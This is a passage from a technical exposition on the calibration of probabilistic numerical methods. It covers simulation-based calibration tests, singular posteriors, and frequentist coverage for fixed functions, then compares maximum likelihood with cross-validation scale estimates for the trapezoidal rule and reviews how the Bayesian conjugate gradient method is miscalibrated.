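exactly as under the prior, so the method is weakly calibrated. But its estimate has the wrong sign. Its mean squared error is 11/9, almost four times that of ignoring the data, and its 95% intervals contain the integral only 27% of the time. Weak calibration compares the draws with the prior as a group and never checks whether each draw is close to the function that produced the data.

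### Testing calibration by simulation

To test whether a method meets this definition, an analyst draws many functions from the prior, runs the method on each, and records $U$. If the method is strongly calibrated, a histogram of the $U$ values should be roughly flat.

The shape of the histogram helps diagnose a failure. If the reported standard deviation is half the right one, the histogram is U-shaped, with 26% of the values in the lowest tenth of the range and 26% in the highest tenth, instead of 10% in each. If the reported standard deviation is double the right one, the histogram has a hump in the middle, and each of these tenths contains only 0.5% of the values. To compute $U$, the analyst must know the true answer for each simulated problem or have a much more accurate approximation to it.

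Cockayne and colleagues applied the tests to five probabilistic solvers for differential equations. They drew 100 sets of parameters for the Lotka–Volterra equations, which model the sizes of a predator and a prey population, and asked each solver for both sizes at the final time. Nine of the ten tests emphatically rejected strong calibration. Some solvers were overconfident and others too cautious. The exception was one solver's result for the first population, which they suggest may be explained by that solver's more exhaustive search for suitable prior settings. They tested only one configuration of each solver, so they do not draw general conclusions.

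None of the tests rejected weak calibration, even in many other configurations. The one-node example suggests why. When the reported standard deviation is half the correct value, the draws have variance 0.306 instead of 0.333. A variance estimated from 100 draws has a relative error of about 14%, so a test could easily miss this 8% difference. By contrast, the squared errors divided by the reported variance average 4 instead of 1, which 100 runs would clearly reveal.

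A test can also miss a problem because it is applied to the wrong quantity. In another experiment, Cockayne and colleagues drew random functions whose typical size doubled from the left end of the interval to the right, then fitted a prior with one constant scale, chosen to suit each data set. The fitted scale is a compromise, so we expect the reported uncertainty to be too large near the left end and too small near the right. A test at the midpoint had little power to detect this. They did better by using half the simulated functions to find the most revealing point and the other half to carry out the test there.

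With a million simulations, a test can detect even small departures from calibration. Cockayne and colleagues tested a normal approximation to a posterior that is not quite normal, with up to 20 observations. The approximation improved with more observations, but the test still rejected strong calibration at every sample size. A significant result may therefore reflect a trivial error, and Cockayne and colleagues suggest that a measure of miscalibration would often be more useful than a test.

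*Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (LeDuc, 2026) addresses this problem and the opposite one, where each simulation takes so much computation that only a few are possible. The method needs only nested intervals, not a full distribution. If the 50% and 75% intervals are calibrated, for example, the truth should fall inside the wider one but outside the narrower one in 25% of runs. LeDuc counts how often the truth falls in each gap and calculates a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the counts. One hypothesis is that the intervals are calibrated, and the other leaves the gap probabilities unknown.

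In LeDuc's experiment, a filter tracked a mass on a spring but assumed the spring was linear. When the spring was moderately nonlinear, the test found strong evidence of miscalibration in 9% of trials with 20 runs, 64% with 200 and 98% with 2,000. When the filter's model was correct, the test raised one false alarm in 1,000 trials with 20 runs, and none with more runs. LeDuc also allows a tolerance, so a user can accept, for example, 95% intervals whose true coverage is between about 93% and 97%.

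An analyst who finds a method miscalibrated can use the same simulations to correct it. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a posterior's standard deviation three times too small, which reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to 49%. They estimated from simulations alone that the posterior should be 3.08 times wider, and widening it by that factor restored coverage to 95.1%.

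Rescaling a distribution by a single factor can correct its average spread but not its shape. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* (2026) reports a test on 200 random problems of locating the sources that produced a set of measurements. Even with the prior's scale set so that the squared errors, divided by the reported variances, averaged 1, the intervals at low and middle probability levels were too wide. This can happen when most errors are small and a few are very large. For the same reason, an average error measured in units of the credible interval is only a rough guide to calibration. Mahsereci and Karvonen, who use such a score for integrals, call it a simple proxy.

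### Exact data and singular posteriors

A Bayesian method that uses exact function values reports no uncertainty about those values. In the one-node example, the reported distribution for $x(2/3)$ is a single point, and the true value always lies on it. $U$ is then always 1, so the method fails the definition of strong calibration for this quantity even though its answer is exactly right. A posterior with zero variance in some directions is called singular. The posterior for the integral is not singular.

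For normal distributions, *Probabilistic Iterative Methods for Linear Systems* (Cockayne, Ipsen and colleagues, 2020) sets separate conditions for directions with zero reported variance and for the rest. Where the reported variance is zero, the reported mean must equal the truth. In the remaining directions, the errors must be standard normal after scaling by the reported covariance. For instance, the posterior variances for the values of $x$ at 1/3, 2/3 and 1 are 1/6, 0 and 1/3. The reported value at 2/3 must therefore be exact, and the other two errors, divided by their standard deviations, must be independent standard normal variables, as they are under the Brownian prior.

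*Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Hegde, Adil and Cockayne, 2024) applies this definition to a computation that depends on the result of another. Estimating a function from noisy data under a Gaussian prior requires solving a linear system, which may be too large to solve fully. The paper proves that if a probabilistic solver for the system is calibrated, then under mild conditions the estimate of the function is also calibrated, once it includes the solver's uncertainty.

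This version of the definition assumes the zero-variance directions are the same for every problem. That holds for fixed nodes, but not for the Bayesian conjugate gradient method, whose search directions depend on the vector $b=Ax$. Its first observation, $b^\top b=x^\top A^\top Ax$, is quadratic in $x$, but the method conditions on it as if it were linear. Hegde and colleagues explain that the resulting posterior is typically much wider than the actual error.

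Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne (2025), in *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG*, therefore use a weaker criterion for this method. It combines all the scaled squared errors into one total,

$$Z=(x_m-x)^\top\Sigma_m^{\dagger}(x_m-x),$$

where $x_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ are the reported mean and covariance after $m$ steps, and $\Sigma_m^\dagger$ is an inverse that ignores the directions with zero variance. If the system has $D$ unknowns, $Z$ should have a chi-squared distribution with $D-m$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $D-m$ squared standard normal variables.

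An existing version of the method chooses its prior by running extra iterations. Vyas and colleagues show that, in the ideal form of this version, $Z$ always equals $D-m$. With 100 unknowns and 10 steps, $Z$ is 90 for every system. A calibrated method would give the same average, but $Z$ would vary between systems with a standard deviation of about 13. In a simulation with 10,000 systems, a practical form of this version produced a U-shaped histogram. When Vyas and colleagues added random noise to the estimate and ran enough extra iterations, the histogram became flat. They conclude that singular posteriors still need a more flexible definition of strong calibration.

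### A population of problems and one fixed problem

All of these definitions describe a population of problems. For one fixed function with exact data, the reported interval either contains the integral or does not.

The functions $\sin(3\pi t/2)$ and $2\sin(3\pi t/2)$ are both zero at 0 and at 2/3, so in the one-node example they give the same data and the same 95% interval, from −0.38 to 0.38. The interval contains the integral of the first function, 0.21, but not that of the second, 0.42. The 95% refers to functions drawn from the prior, including those that give $v=0$. *Probabilistic Iterative Methods for Linear Systems* compares judging calibration from a single problem to asking whether the number 3 is meaningfully related to the distribution $N(0,1)$.

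With noisy data, we can define coverage for one fixed truth, because each repetition has new noise. But a method calibrated under its prior need not have the right coverage for each truth. Suppose that an unknown number $\theta$ has a standard normal prior and that we measure it once, with an independent standard normal error. The posterior for an observation $y$ is $N(y/2,\,1/2)$. Its 95% intervals contain the truth 99.4% of the time if $\theta=0$, 78% of the time if $\theta=2$, and 41% of the time if $\theta=3$. Averaged over the prior, the coverage is 95%.

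*Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) gives two conditions for correct coverage when estimating the integral of a fixed function from noisy values. The bias must be negligible compared with the variation that the noise causes, and the posterior standard deviation must match that variation. The estimate $y/2$ violates both conditions when $\theta=2$. It is biased towards zero, with an average value of 1, and its standard deviation over repeated measurements is 0.5, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.71.

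For a class of differential equations with noisy data, *Bernstein–von Mises theorems for Bayesian probabilistic numerics* shows that, under suitable conditions, the posterior's spread around its mean and the mean's error around one fixed solution approach the same normal distribution as the amount of data grows. The paper describes calibration for such solvers more generally as a largely open question. These results concern random noise in the measurements, which exact function values do not have.

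A possible compromise is to test the method only on unknowns that are consistent with the observed data. Cai and colleagues tried this for the same normal model by drawing values of $\theta$ from the posterior and simulating a new measurement for each. Even the exact posterior fails this test. Correcting it based on the test result would make it worse: for $y=1$, its mean would move from 0.5 to 0.75 and its standard deviation would fall from 0.71 to 0.61. When the data are exact function values, the exact posterior passes because every function drawn from it reproduces the original data. But passing does not show whether the prior suits the function at hand, since the test functions come from the same prior.

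In its ideal form, the randomised solver of Vyas and colleagues runs the conjugate gradient method until it has the exact solution, then adds noise with the covariance it reports. Over repeated runs on one fixed problem, the reported region therefore contains the solution at the stated rate, whatever the size of the noise. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a user of the practical version, having run the extra iterations, could keep the more accurate estimate. They reply that a calibrated distribution can be more useful when the estimate feeds into a further computation and its error is still large. However, the stated probability describes the noise the program added rather than uncertainty that was already there.

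## How the error bars behave for a particular function

Most users need to integrate only one function. We can check how well the Brownian error bar works for them by applying the trapezoidal rule to functions whose integrals we know. With $n$ equal intervals and scale $\sigma=1$, the posterior standard deviation is $1/(n\sqrt{12})$, whatever values the function takes at the nodes.

### Two integrals with known answers

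The table compares the actual error with the reported standard deviation for two smooth functions.

| Function | Intervals | Error | Reported standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^t$ | 10 | 0.00143 | 0.0289 | 0.05 |
| $e^t$ | 100 | 0.0000143 | 0.00289 | 0.005 |
| $\sin^2(10\pi t)$ | 10 | 0.5 | 0.0289 | 17.3 |
| $\sin^2(10\pi t)$ | 11 | 0 | 0.0262 | 0 |

For $e^t$ the error bar is too wide, and more intervals make the mismatch worse. The classical error formula explains why. If $x$ has a continuous second derivative, the trapezoidal estimate exceeds the integral by

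$$\frac{x''(\xi)}{12n^2}$$

for some point $\xi$ between 0 and 1. Ten times as many intervals therefore cut the error by a factor of about 100, but the standard deviation only by a factor of 10. This caution costs computing time. Someone who needs an error below 0.001 could stop at 12 intervals, but someone who waits for the standard deviation to fall below 0.001 would use 289.

The other function equals $(1-\cos 20\pi t)/2$, and its cosine completes ten cycles between 0 and 1. With ten intervals, every node falls on a peak of the cosine, where the function is zero, so the rule returns 0 instead of 0.5. The error is 17 times the reported standard deviation. If the integral had the reported normal distribution, an error this large would have a probability below $10^{-66}$. The rule fails in the same way with one, two or five intervals. With any other number, the sampled cosine values cancel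 and the estimate is exact. The reported standard deviation barely changes between ten intervals and eleven, although the error falls from 0.5 to zero.

Neither result contradicts the proof that the posterior is calibrated under its own prior, since smooth functions have probability zero under that prior.

### Estimating the scale by maximum likelihood

With $\sigma$ fixed at 1, the function values have no effect on the width of the bar. The usual remedy is to estimate $\sigma$ from those values. Under the Brownian prior, the changes between neighbouring nodes are independent normal variables with variance $\sigma^2h$. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

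$$-\frac n2\log\sigma^2-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2h}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(x(t_i)-x(t_{i-1})\big)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and using $nh=1$ gives

$$\hat\sigma^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\big(x(t_i)-x(t_{i-1})\big)^2.$$

This is the sum of squared changes that distinguished Brownian paths from smooth functions earlier. The formula uses only changes, so it does not matter that $e^t$ starts at 1 instead of 0.

For $e^t$, the estimated $\hat\sigma$ is 0.565 with ten intervals and 0.179 with a hundred. Using these estimates, the standard deviations become 0.0163 and 0.000516. They are still too large by factors of 11 and 36, but without the estimates the factors were 20 and 202.

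For $\sin^2(10\pi t)$ with ten intervals, all the changes are zero. The likelihood then grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, so the estimate is $\hat\sigma=0$. The method now returns an integral of exactly 0 with no uncertainty, which is worse than the original error bar. This function and the zero function produce identical data, so no other way of estimating the scale from these values could distinguish them.

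Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, studied how Gaussian process error bars behave for one fixed function, evaluated without noise, as the number of evaluations grows. They call a model asymptotically overconfident if the ratio of the error to the reported standard deviation tends to infinity, underconfident if it tends to zero, and honest if the ratio does neither. They warn that this kind of honesty is a weak requirement and guarantees nothing for a finite number of evaluations.

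Their analysis starts from the identity

$$\hat\sigma=\frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s$ is the posterior mean and the norm is that of the prior's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Suppose that $x$ belongs to this space. Since $s$ is the function of smallest norm that fits the data, $\lVert s\rVert\le\lVert x\rVert$, and so $\hat\sigma\le\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt n$. Suppose also that, from some $n$ onwards, the nodes always include one particular point where $x$ is not zero. Then $\lVert s\rVert$ cannot fall below the norm of the smoothest function through that single value, so $\hat\sigma$ shrinks exactly in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$.

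The worst-case bound limits the error to $\lVert x\rVert$ times the standard deviation for $\sigma=1$. Dividing by the estimated standard deviation gives

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{reported standard deviation}}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\hat\sigma},$$

which grows no faster than $\sqrt n$. Overconfidence can therefore develop only slowly. This is an upper limit, and Karvonen and colleagues do not show that any function reaches it. Their numerical tests gave some evidence that the limit is not tight.

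The trapezoidal rule has the opposite problem, which follows from the classical error formula. If $x''$ is bounded, the error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2}$, while the estimated standard deviation shrinks like $n^{-3/2}$, so the model is underconfident. If $x''$ also stays above some positive number, the ratio of the estimated standard deviation to the error grows at exactly the rate $\sqrt n$. The exponential function meets this condition, and its ratios of 11 and 36 differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$.

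Estimating the scale matters more when the prior is too smooth for the function. For functions of $d$ variables, let $\alpha$ be the smoothness of the prior's reproducing kernel Hilbert space and $\beta$ the smoothness of the function, both measured roughly by the number of square-integrable derivatives. With a fixed scale, Karvonen and colleagues bound the ratio of error to reported standard deviation after $n$ evaluations by a multiple of $n^{(\alpha-\beta)/d}$. With the estimated scale, the bound is $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$, however much $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. For $d=1$, $\alpha=3$, $\beta=1$ and $n=100$, the bound is 10,000 with a fixed scale and 10 with the estimated scale, ignoring constants and logarithms.

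The second bound holds only if the nodes spread evenly and the function vanishes near the edge of the domain. The function's smoothness must also be exactly $\beta$, meaning that its high-frequency components are neither much larger nor much smaller than that smoothness implies. If the user knows only that the function has at least $\beta$ derivatives, and $\beta<\alpha$, the theorem gives no guarantee.

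The sine example is consistent with these results, which concern a fixed function as $n$ increases. The example uses a different function for each $n$, $\sin^2(n\pi t)$, which is zero at all the nodes and has an integral of 0.5.

### Estimating the scale by cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation is another way to estimate the scale. It predicts each function value from the others and compares the squared errors with the variances that the prior gives these predictions. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) compared it with maximum likelihood under the Brownian prior, for exact data and functions with $x(0)=0$.

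Under this prior the calculation is short. The prediction for an interior node is the average of its two neighbours, with variance $h/2$. The last node has a neighbour on one side only, so its prediction is the value at that neighbour, with variance $h$. Writing $x_i$ for $x(t_i)$, the average of the squared errors divided by these variances is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\rm CV}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(x_{i-1}-2x_i+x_{i+1}\big)^2+\big(x_n-x_{n-1}\big)^2.$$

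When the function is smooth, the second differences in the sum are much smaller than the changes themselves, so this estimator can reflect smoothness that the maximum likelihood estimate does not. Values near the ends of the interval are harder to predict than values in the middle, and the terms at the ends can dominate the sum. Naslidnyk and colleagues therefore also propose interior cross-validation, which drops the terms for the first and last nodes.

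Suppose a function $x$ has $l$ continuous derivatives, and the last of them changes by at most a constant times $|s-t|^a$ between $s$ and $t$, with $0<a\le1$. Its smoothness is then $r=l+a$. Brownian paths have smoothness just below 1/2, and integrated Brownian paths just below 3/2. The error of a chord between two nodes is typically of order $h^r$ when $r\le2$, and the posterior standard deviation there is of order $\hat\sigma\sqrt h$. For the two to shrink at the same rate, $\hat\sigma^2$ must be of order $n^{1-2r}$. The table gives the rates that Naslidnyk and colleagues proved.

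| Smoothness $r$ | Maximum likelihood | Leave-one-out | Interior cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | $n^{1-2r}$ | $n^{1-2r}$ | $n^{1-2r}$ |
| 1 to 3/2 | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{1-2r}$ | $n^{1-2r}$ |
| 3/2 to 2 | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2}$ | $n^{1-2r}$ |
| Above 2 | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2}$ | $n^{-3}$ |

For a fixed function, the $n^{-1}$ entries are exact rates unless the function is identically zero, and the other entries are upper bounds on $\hat\sigma^2$. The bounds require the longest gap between nodes to shrink like $1/n$. Naslidnyk and colleagues show that the rates are also exact on average when $x$ is a random function of smoothness $r<2$, either a fractional Brownian motion (a generalization of Brownian motion that can be rougher or smoother) or its integral.

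For these random functions, they also compare the posterior mean's expected squared error at a point with the expected reported variance. At the worst point, the ratio of the two stays between two positive constants when $r$ is below 1 for maximum likelihood, below 3/2 for leave-one-out, and below 2 for the interior version. When $r$ is above the limit for either of the first two methods, that method's error bars become too wide. In one simulated integrated Brownian path, maximum likelihood gave $\hat\sigma^2=0.067$ and leave-one-out gave 0.019, so the maximum likelihood bars were almost twice as wide.

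These results favour cross-validation for function values, but the results can differ for integrals. For $e^t$, the standard deviations of the integral are as follows.

| Scale | 10 intervals | Bar ÷ error | 100 intervals | Bar ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.0289 | 20 | 0.00289 | 202 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.0163 | 11 | 0.000516 | 36 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.0075 | 5.3 | 0.000078 | 5.5 |
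| Interior cross-validation | 0.0011 | 0.74 | 0.0000036 | 0.25 |

The leave-one-out error bar stays about five times too wide, so it shrinks at the same rate as the error, but this is partly luck. With ten intervals, 98% of $\hat\sigma^2_{\rm CV}$ comes from the last node, where the prediction is off because $e^t$ is still increasing. That term would be much smaller for a function that levelled off at the right end.

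The interior version adapts best to function values. Halfway between nodes, its bar is 2.6 times the root-mean-square error with ten intervals and 2.8 times with a hundred. But it becomes overconfident for the integral, and with a hundred intervals the true value is four standard deviations from the estimate. Under the Brownian prior, the gaps between the function and its chords are independent from one interval to the next, so positive and negative areas should partly cancel. The chords of $e^t$ all lie above the curve, so none of the errors cancel. Rescaling the prior cannot correct this, because the gaps remain independent at every scale.

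### Coverage when the prior is right and the data are noisy

So far the prior has been wrong for the function. Coverage can be poor for some true values even when the prior is right, as the earlier example with one noisy measurement showed. Two papers show that when the unknown is a whole function, this can remain true however much data the user collects.

Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, considered a smooth function measured with noise at $n$ equally spaced points, under a Gaussian prior. He studied credible regions for the whole function, based on the size of the posterior mean's error. The coverage of a region with posterior probability $1-\alpha$ tends to be larger than $1-\alpha$. But for almost every function drawn from the prior, the coverage falls below any positive number for infinitely many values of $n$.

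Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, explained this with a simpler model. The unknown is an infinite list of numbers $\beta_1,\beta_2,\dots$, which can be the coefficients of a function in a suitable basis. The prior makes them independent normal variables with variances proportional to $i^{-a}$ for some $a>1$. Brownian motion corresponds to $a=2$ and integrated Brownian motion to $a=4$. We observe each number with independent normal noise of variance $1/n$, and the error is

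$$T_n=\sum_i\big(\beta_i-\hat\beta_i\big)^2,$$

where $\hat\beta_i$ is the posterior mean.

Given the data, $T_n$ is approximately normal, with some mean $C_n$ and variance $D_n$. Now fix the true $\beta$ and repeat the measurements. Freedman shows that

$$T_n=C_n+\sqrt{F_n}\,U_n(\beta)+\sqrt{G_n}\,V_n,$$

where $V_n$ comes mostly from the noise and is approximately standard normal. The term $U_n(\beta)$ depends only on the true $\beta$. It measures how much the prior's shrinkage biases the estimate for this particular truth, compared with a typical one. To leading order $F_n+G_n=D_n$, so the posterior variance counts the bias as if it were random.

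For a Brownian prior, Freedman's formulas make $F_n$ one eighth of $D_n$ and $G_n$ seven eighths. For large $n$, the ball around the estimate with 95% posterior probability has coverage of about 96% if $U_n=0$, 84% if $U_n=2$ and 45% if $U_n=5$. Over the prior, $U_n$ is approximately standard normal, so the average coverage is 95% and most functions have coverage close to that at any given $n$. But for almost every fixed function, $U_n$ takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values as $n$ grows, so coverage is poor at infinitely many sample sizes. Freedman shows that $U_n$ grows slowly, no faster than a multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$.

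The error bars are much worse for some other functions, though the prior gives these functions zero probability in total. Under the Brownian-type prior, the posterior expected squared error is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Freedman shows that arbitrarily close to any function there is another for which the actual squared error shrinks only like $n^{-\rho}$, where $\rho$ can be any small positive number. For such a function, the coverage of the 95% ball tends to zero.

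Priors whose variances fall exponentially with $i$ avoid this problem. The bias term becomes negligible, and the posterior distribution of $T_n$ and its distribution over repeated measurements merge for most functions drawn from the prior. For problems with infinitely many unknowns, Freedman advises that "frequentist coverage probabilities must be computed", not inferred from the posterior. The calculations do not carry over directly to exact function values, because these have no noise and so do not vary between measurements.

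### Linear systems

The Bayesian conjugate gradient method is miscalibrated for a different reason, because its posterior does not account for the search directions' dependence on the unknown $x$. Suppose that $A$ is the earlier diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, that $x$ comes from the prior $N(0,A^{-1})$, and that the method takes one step. One direction remains unexplored, and the error in that direction, divided by its reported standard deviation, should have a mean square of 1. It does if the search direction is chosen without looking at $b$. When the method searches along $b$, the mean square works out to only 0.36, so the reported variance is almost three times too large. Searching along $b$ can remove a large part of the error, but the variance is calculated as if the direction were arbitrary.

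The discrepancy grows with the number of steps. Cockayne and colleagues measure errors on the scale of the prior covariance. On this scale, the posterior expects a total squared error of $D-m$ after $m$ steps on a system with $D$ unknowns, so each step lowers the total by 1. The actual error usually shrinks geometrically. For the prior $A^{-1}$, their bound on the error after $m$ steps, relative to the error at the start, is

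$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\right)^m,$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $A$ to the smallest. With 100 unknowns, $\kappa=100$ and 20 steps, the bound is 0.036. If the squared error was 100 at the start, as the prior expects, it is now at most 0.13, while the posterior still expects 80.

Cockayne and colleagues suggest treating the scale of the prior as unknown and estimating it from the same observations. In this example, that makes the error bars worse. The estimated squared scale is the squared error removed so far divided by the number of steps, so the more error the search removes in a given number of steps, the larger the solution is estimated to be. Here the estimate is almost 100/20, or 5, which makes the error bars more than twice as wide, although they were already much too wide.

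The version that runs extra iterations to set its covariance has another fault. If step $k$ moves the estimate by the vector $\alpha_ks_k$, the remaining error after $m$ steps is the sum of all the later moves,

$$x-x_m=\sum_{k>m}\alpha_ks_k,$$

and this version uses the same moves to build the covariance,

$$\Sigma_m=\sum_{k>m}(\alpha_ks_k)(\alpha_ks_k)^\top.$$

The size of the covariance is now right, but the error is always exactly one reported standard deviation along every remaining direction. This is why the total scaled squared error was exactly 90 for every system in the earlier example. In a test of one combination of the unknowns, these aligned errors can add up, which produced the U-shaped histogram typical of an overconfident method.

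The 2025 repair by Vyas and colleagues replaces each later move with $\alpha_k(1+z_k)s_k$, where $z_k$ is a fresh standard normal draw, and adds these moves to the estimate. The error along each direction is then $-\alpha_kz_ks_k$, which has exactly the reported distribution. On average, the randomised estimate is no more accurate than $x_m$, because the noise adds as much squared error as the extra iterations remove.

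In practice the user cannot run the extra iterations to the end, and the calibration depends on when they stop. In the simulation that gave a flat histogram, Vyas and colleagues stopped the main iterations once the residual $b-Ax_m$ fell to 10% of the size of $b$, and the extra iterations once it fell to 0.001%. When they stopped the extra iterations at 1%, the histogram was still U-shaped, though less so than without randomisation. Across repeated tests, the version without randomisation was about equally miscalibrated however many extra iterations it used.

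The solver was also tested inside a larger computation, which estimated one property of a porous material from four noisy measurements of a flow through it. Each candidate value required solving a system with 475 unknowns. Ordinary conjugate gradients, stopped early, gave an estimate that was too high, and the older extra-iteration method gave one that was too low. The randomised method's estimate was also too low, but by much less, and its wider posterior put more probability near the true value. This was a single problem with one set of data, and the practical version still assigns zero uncertainty to every direction that the extra iterations do not reach.

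### What each remedy assumes

The two integrands from the start of the section show what different remedies require. Every result in the table uses eleven function values. The error bar is one standard deviation for the probabilistic methods and a guaranteed bound for the classical method.

| Method | Error for $e^t$ | Bar for $e^t$ | Error for $\sin^2(10\pi t)$ | Bar for $\sin^2(10\pi t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
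| Brownian prior, $\sigma=1$ | 0.00143 | 0.0289 | 0.5 | 0.0289 |
| Brownian prior, maximum likelihood | 0.00143 | 0.0163 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Brownian prior, $\sigma=1$ | 0.00009 | 0.0004 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
| Bound from the second derivative | 0.00143 | 0.0023 | 0.5 | 1.64 |
| Average at random points | about 0.15 | 0.15 | about 0.11 | 0.11 |

A smoother prior suits $e^t$ better. With an integrated Brownian path whose starting value and slope are free, the estimate is 16 times more accurate, and the error bar is about five times the error instead of 20. But with a hundred intervals and the scale still fixed, the error bar is 42 times the error, because $e^t$ is smoother than this prior assumes too. With the same change of prior, the estimate for the sine function goes from 17 standard deviations off to nearly 1,200. Changing the prior helps only if the user knows something true about the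 function that the old prior left out.

Estimating the scale or smoothness requires less knowledge in advance, but it assumes that the function's behaviour at the nodes is a fair guide to its behaviour between them. Statisticians express this as a self-similarity condition, which requires the function's fine detail to be in proportion to its coarser features. Naslidnyk and colleagues write that such conditions define functions that "cannot 'deceive' parameter estimators". They tried to use one to prove matching lower bounds for their scale estimates, but the resulting bounds were too weak. Karvonen and colleagues note that multiplying the estimated scale by $\sqrt n$ would rule out asymptotic overconfidence for functions in the prior's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, though they doubt that this is statistically justified. It would not help in the sine example with ten intervals, because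 the estimated scale there is zero.

A classical bound replaces the prior with a limit on a derivative. If the user knows that $|x''|\le M$, the trapezoidal error is at most $M/(12n^2)$. For $e^t$, where $M=e$, this is only 1.6 times the actual error with either ten or a hundred intervals. For the sine function, $M$ is about 1,974, and the bound with ten intervals is 1.64, which is loose but correct. No finite set of function values can establish $M$, so the user must get it from the function's formula or other knowledge of the function. The bound also doesn't give probabilities for smaller errors, which a later computation may need.

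Error bars from randomly placed points don't require a bound on the derivatives of $x$. The average of $x$ at eleven independent uniform points has an expected value equal to the integral, and its standard deviation is that of $x(t)$ for a random $t$, divided by $\sqrt{11}$. The user can estimate this standard deviation from the sampled values, and with enough points the resulting intervals have approximately the stated coverage for each fixed function with finite variance. The intervals need no prior for $x$, because the randomness comes from the computer's choice of points. But for $e^t$ the typical error is about 100 times that of the trapezoidal rule with the same number of evaluations.
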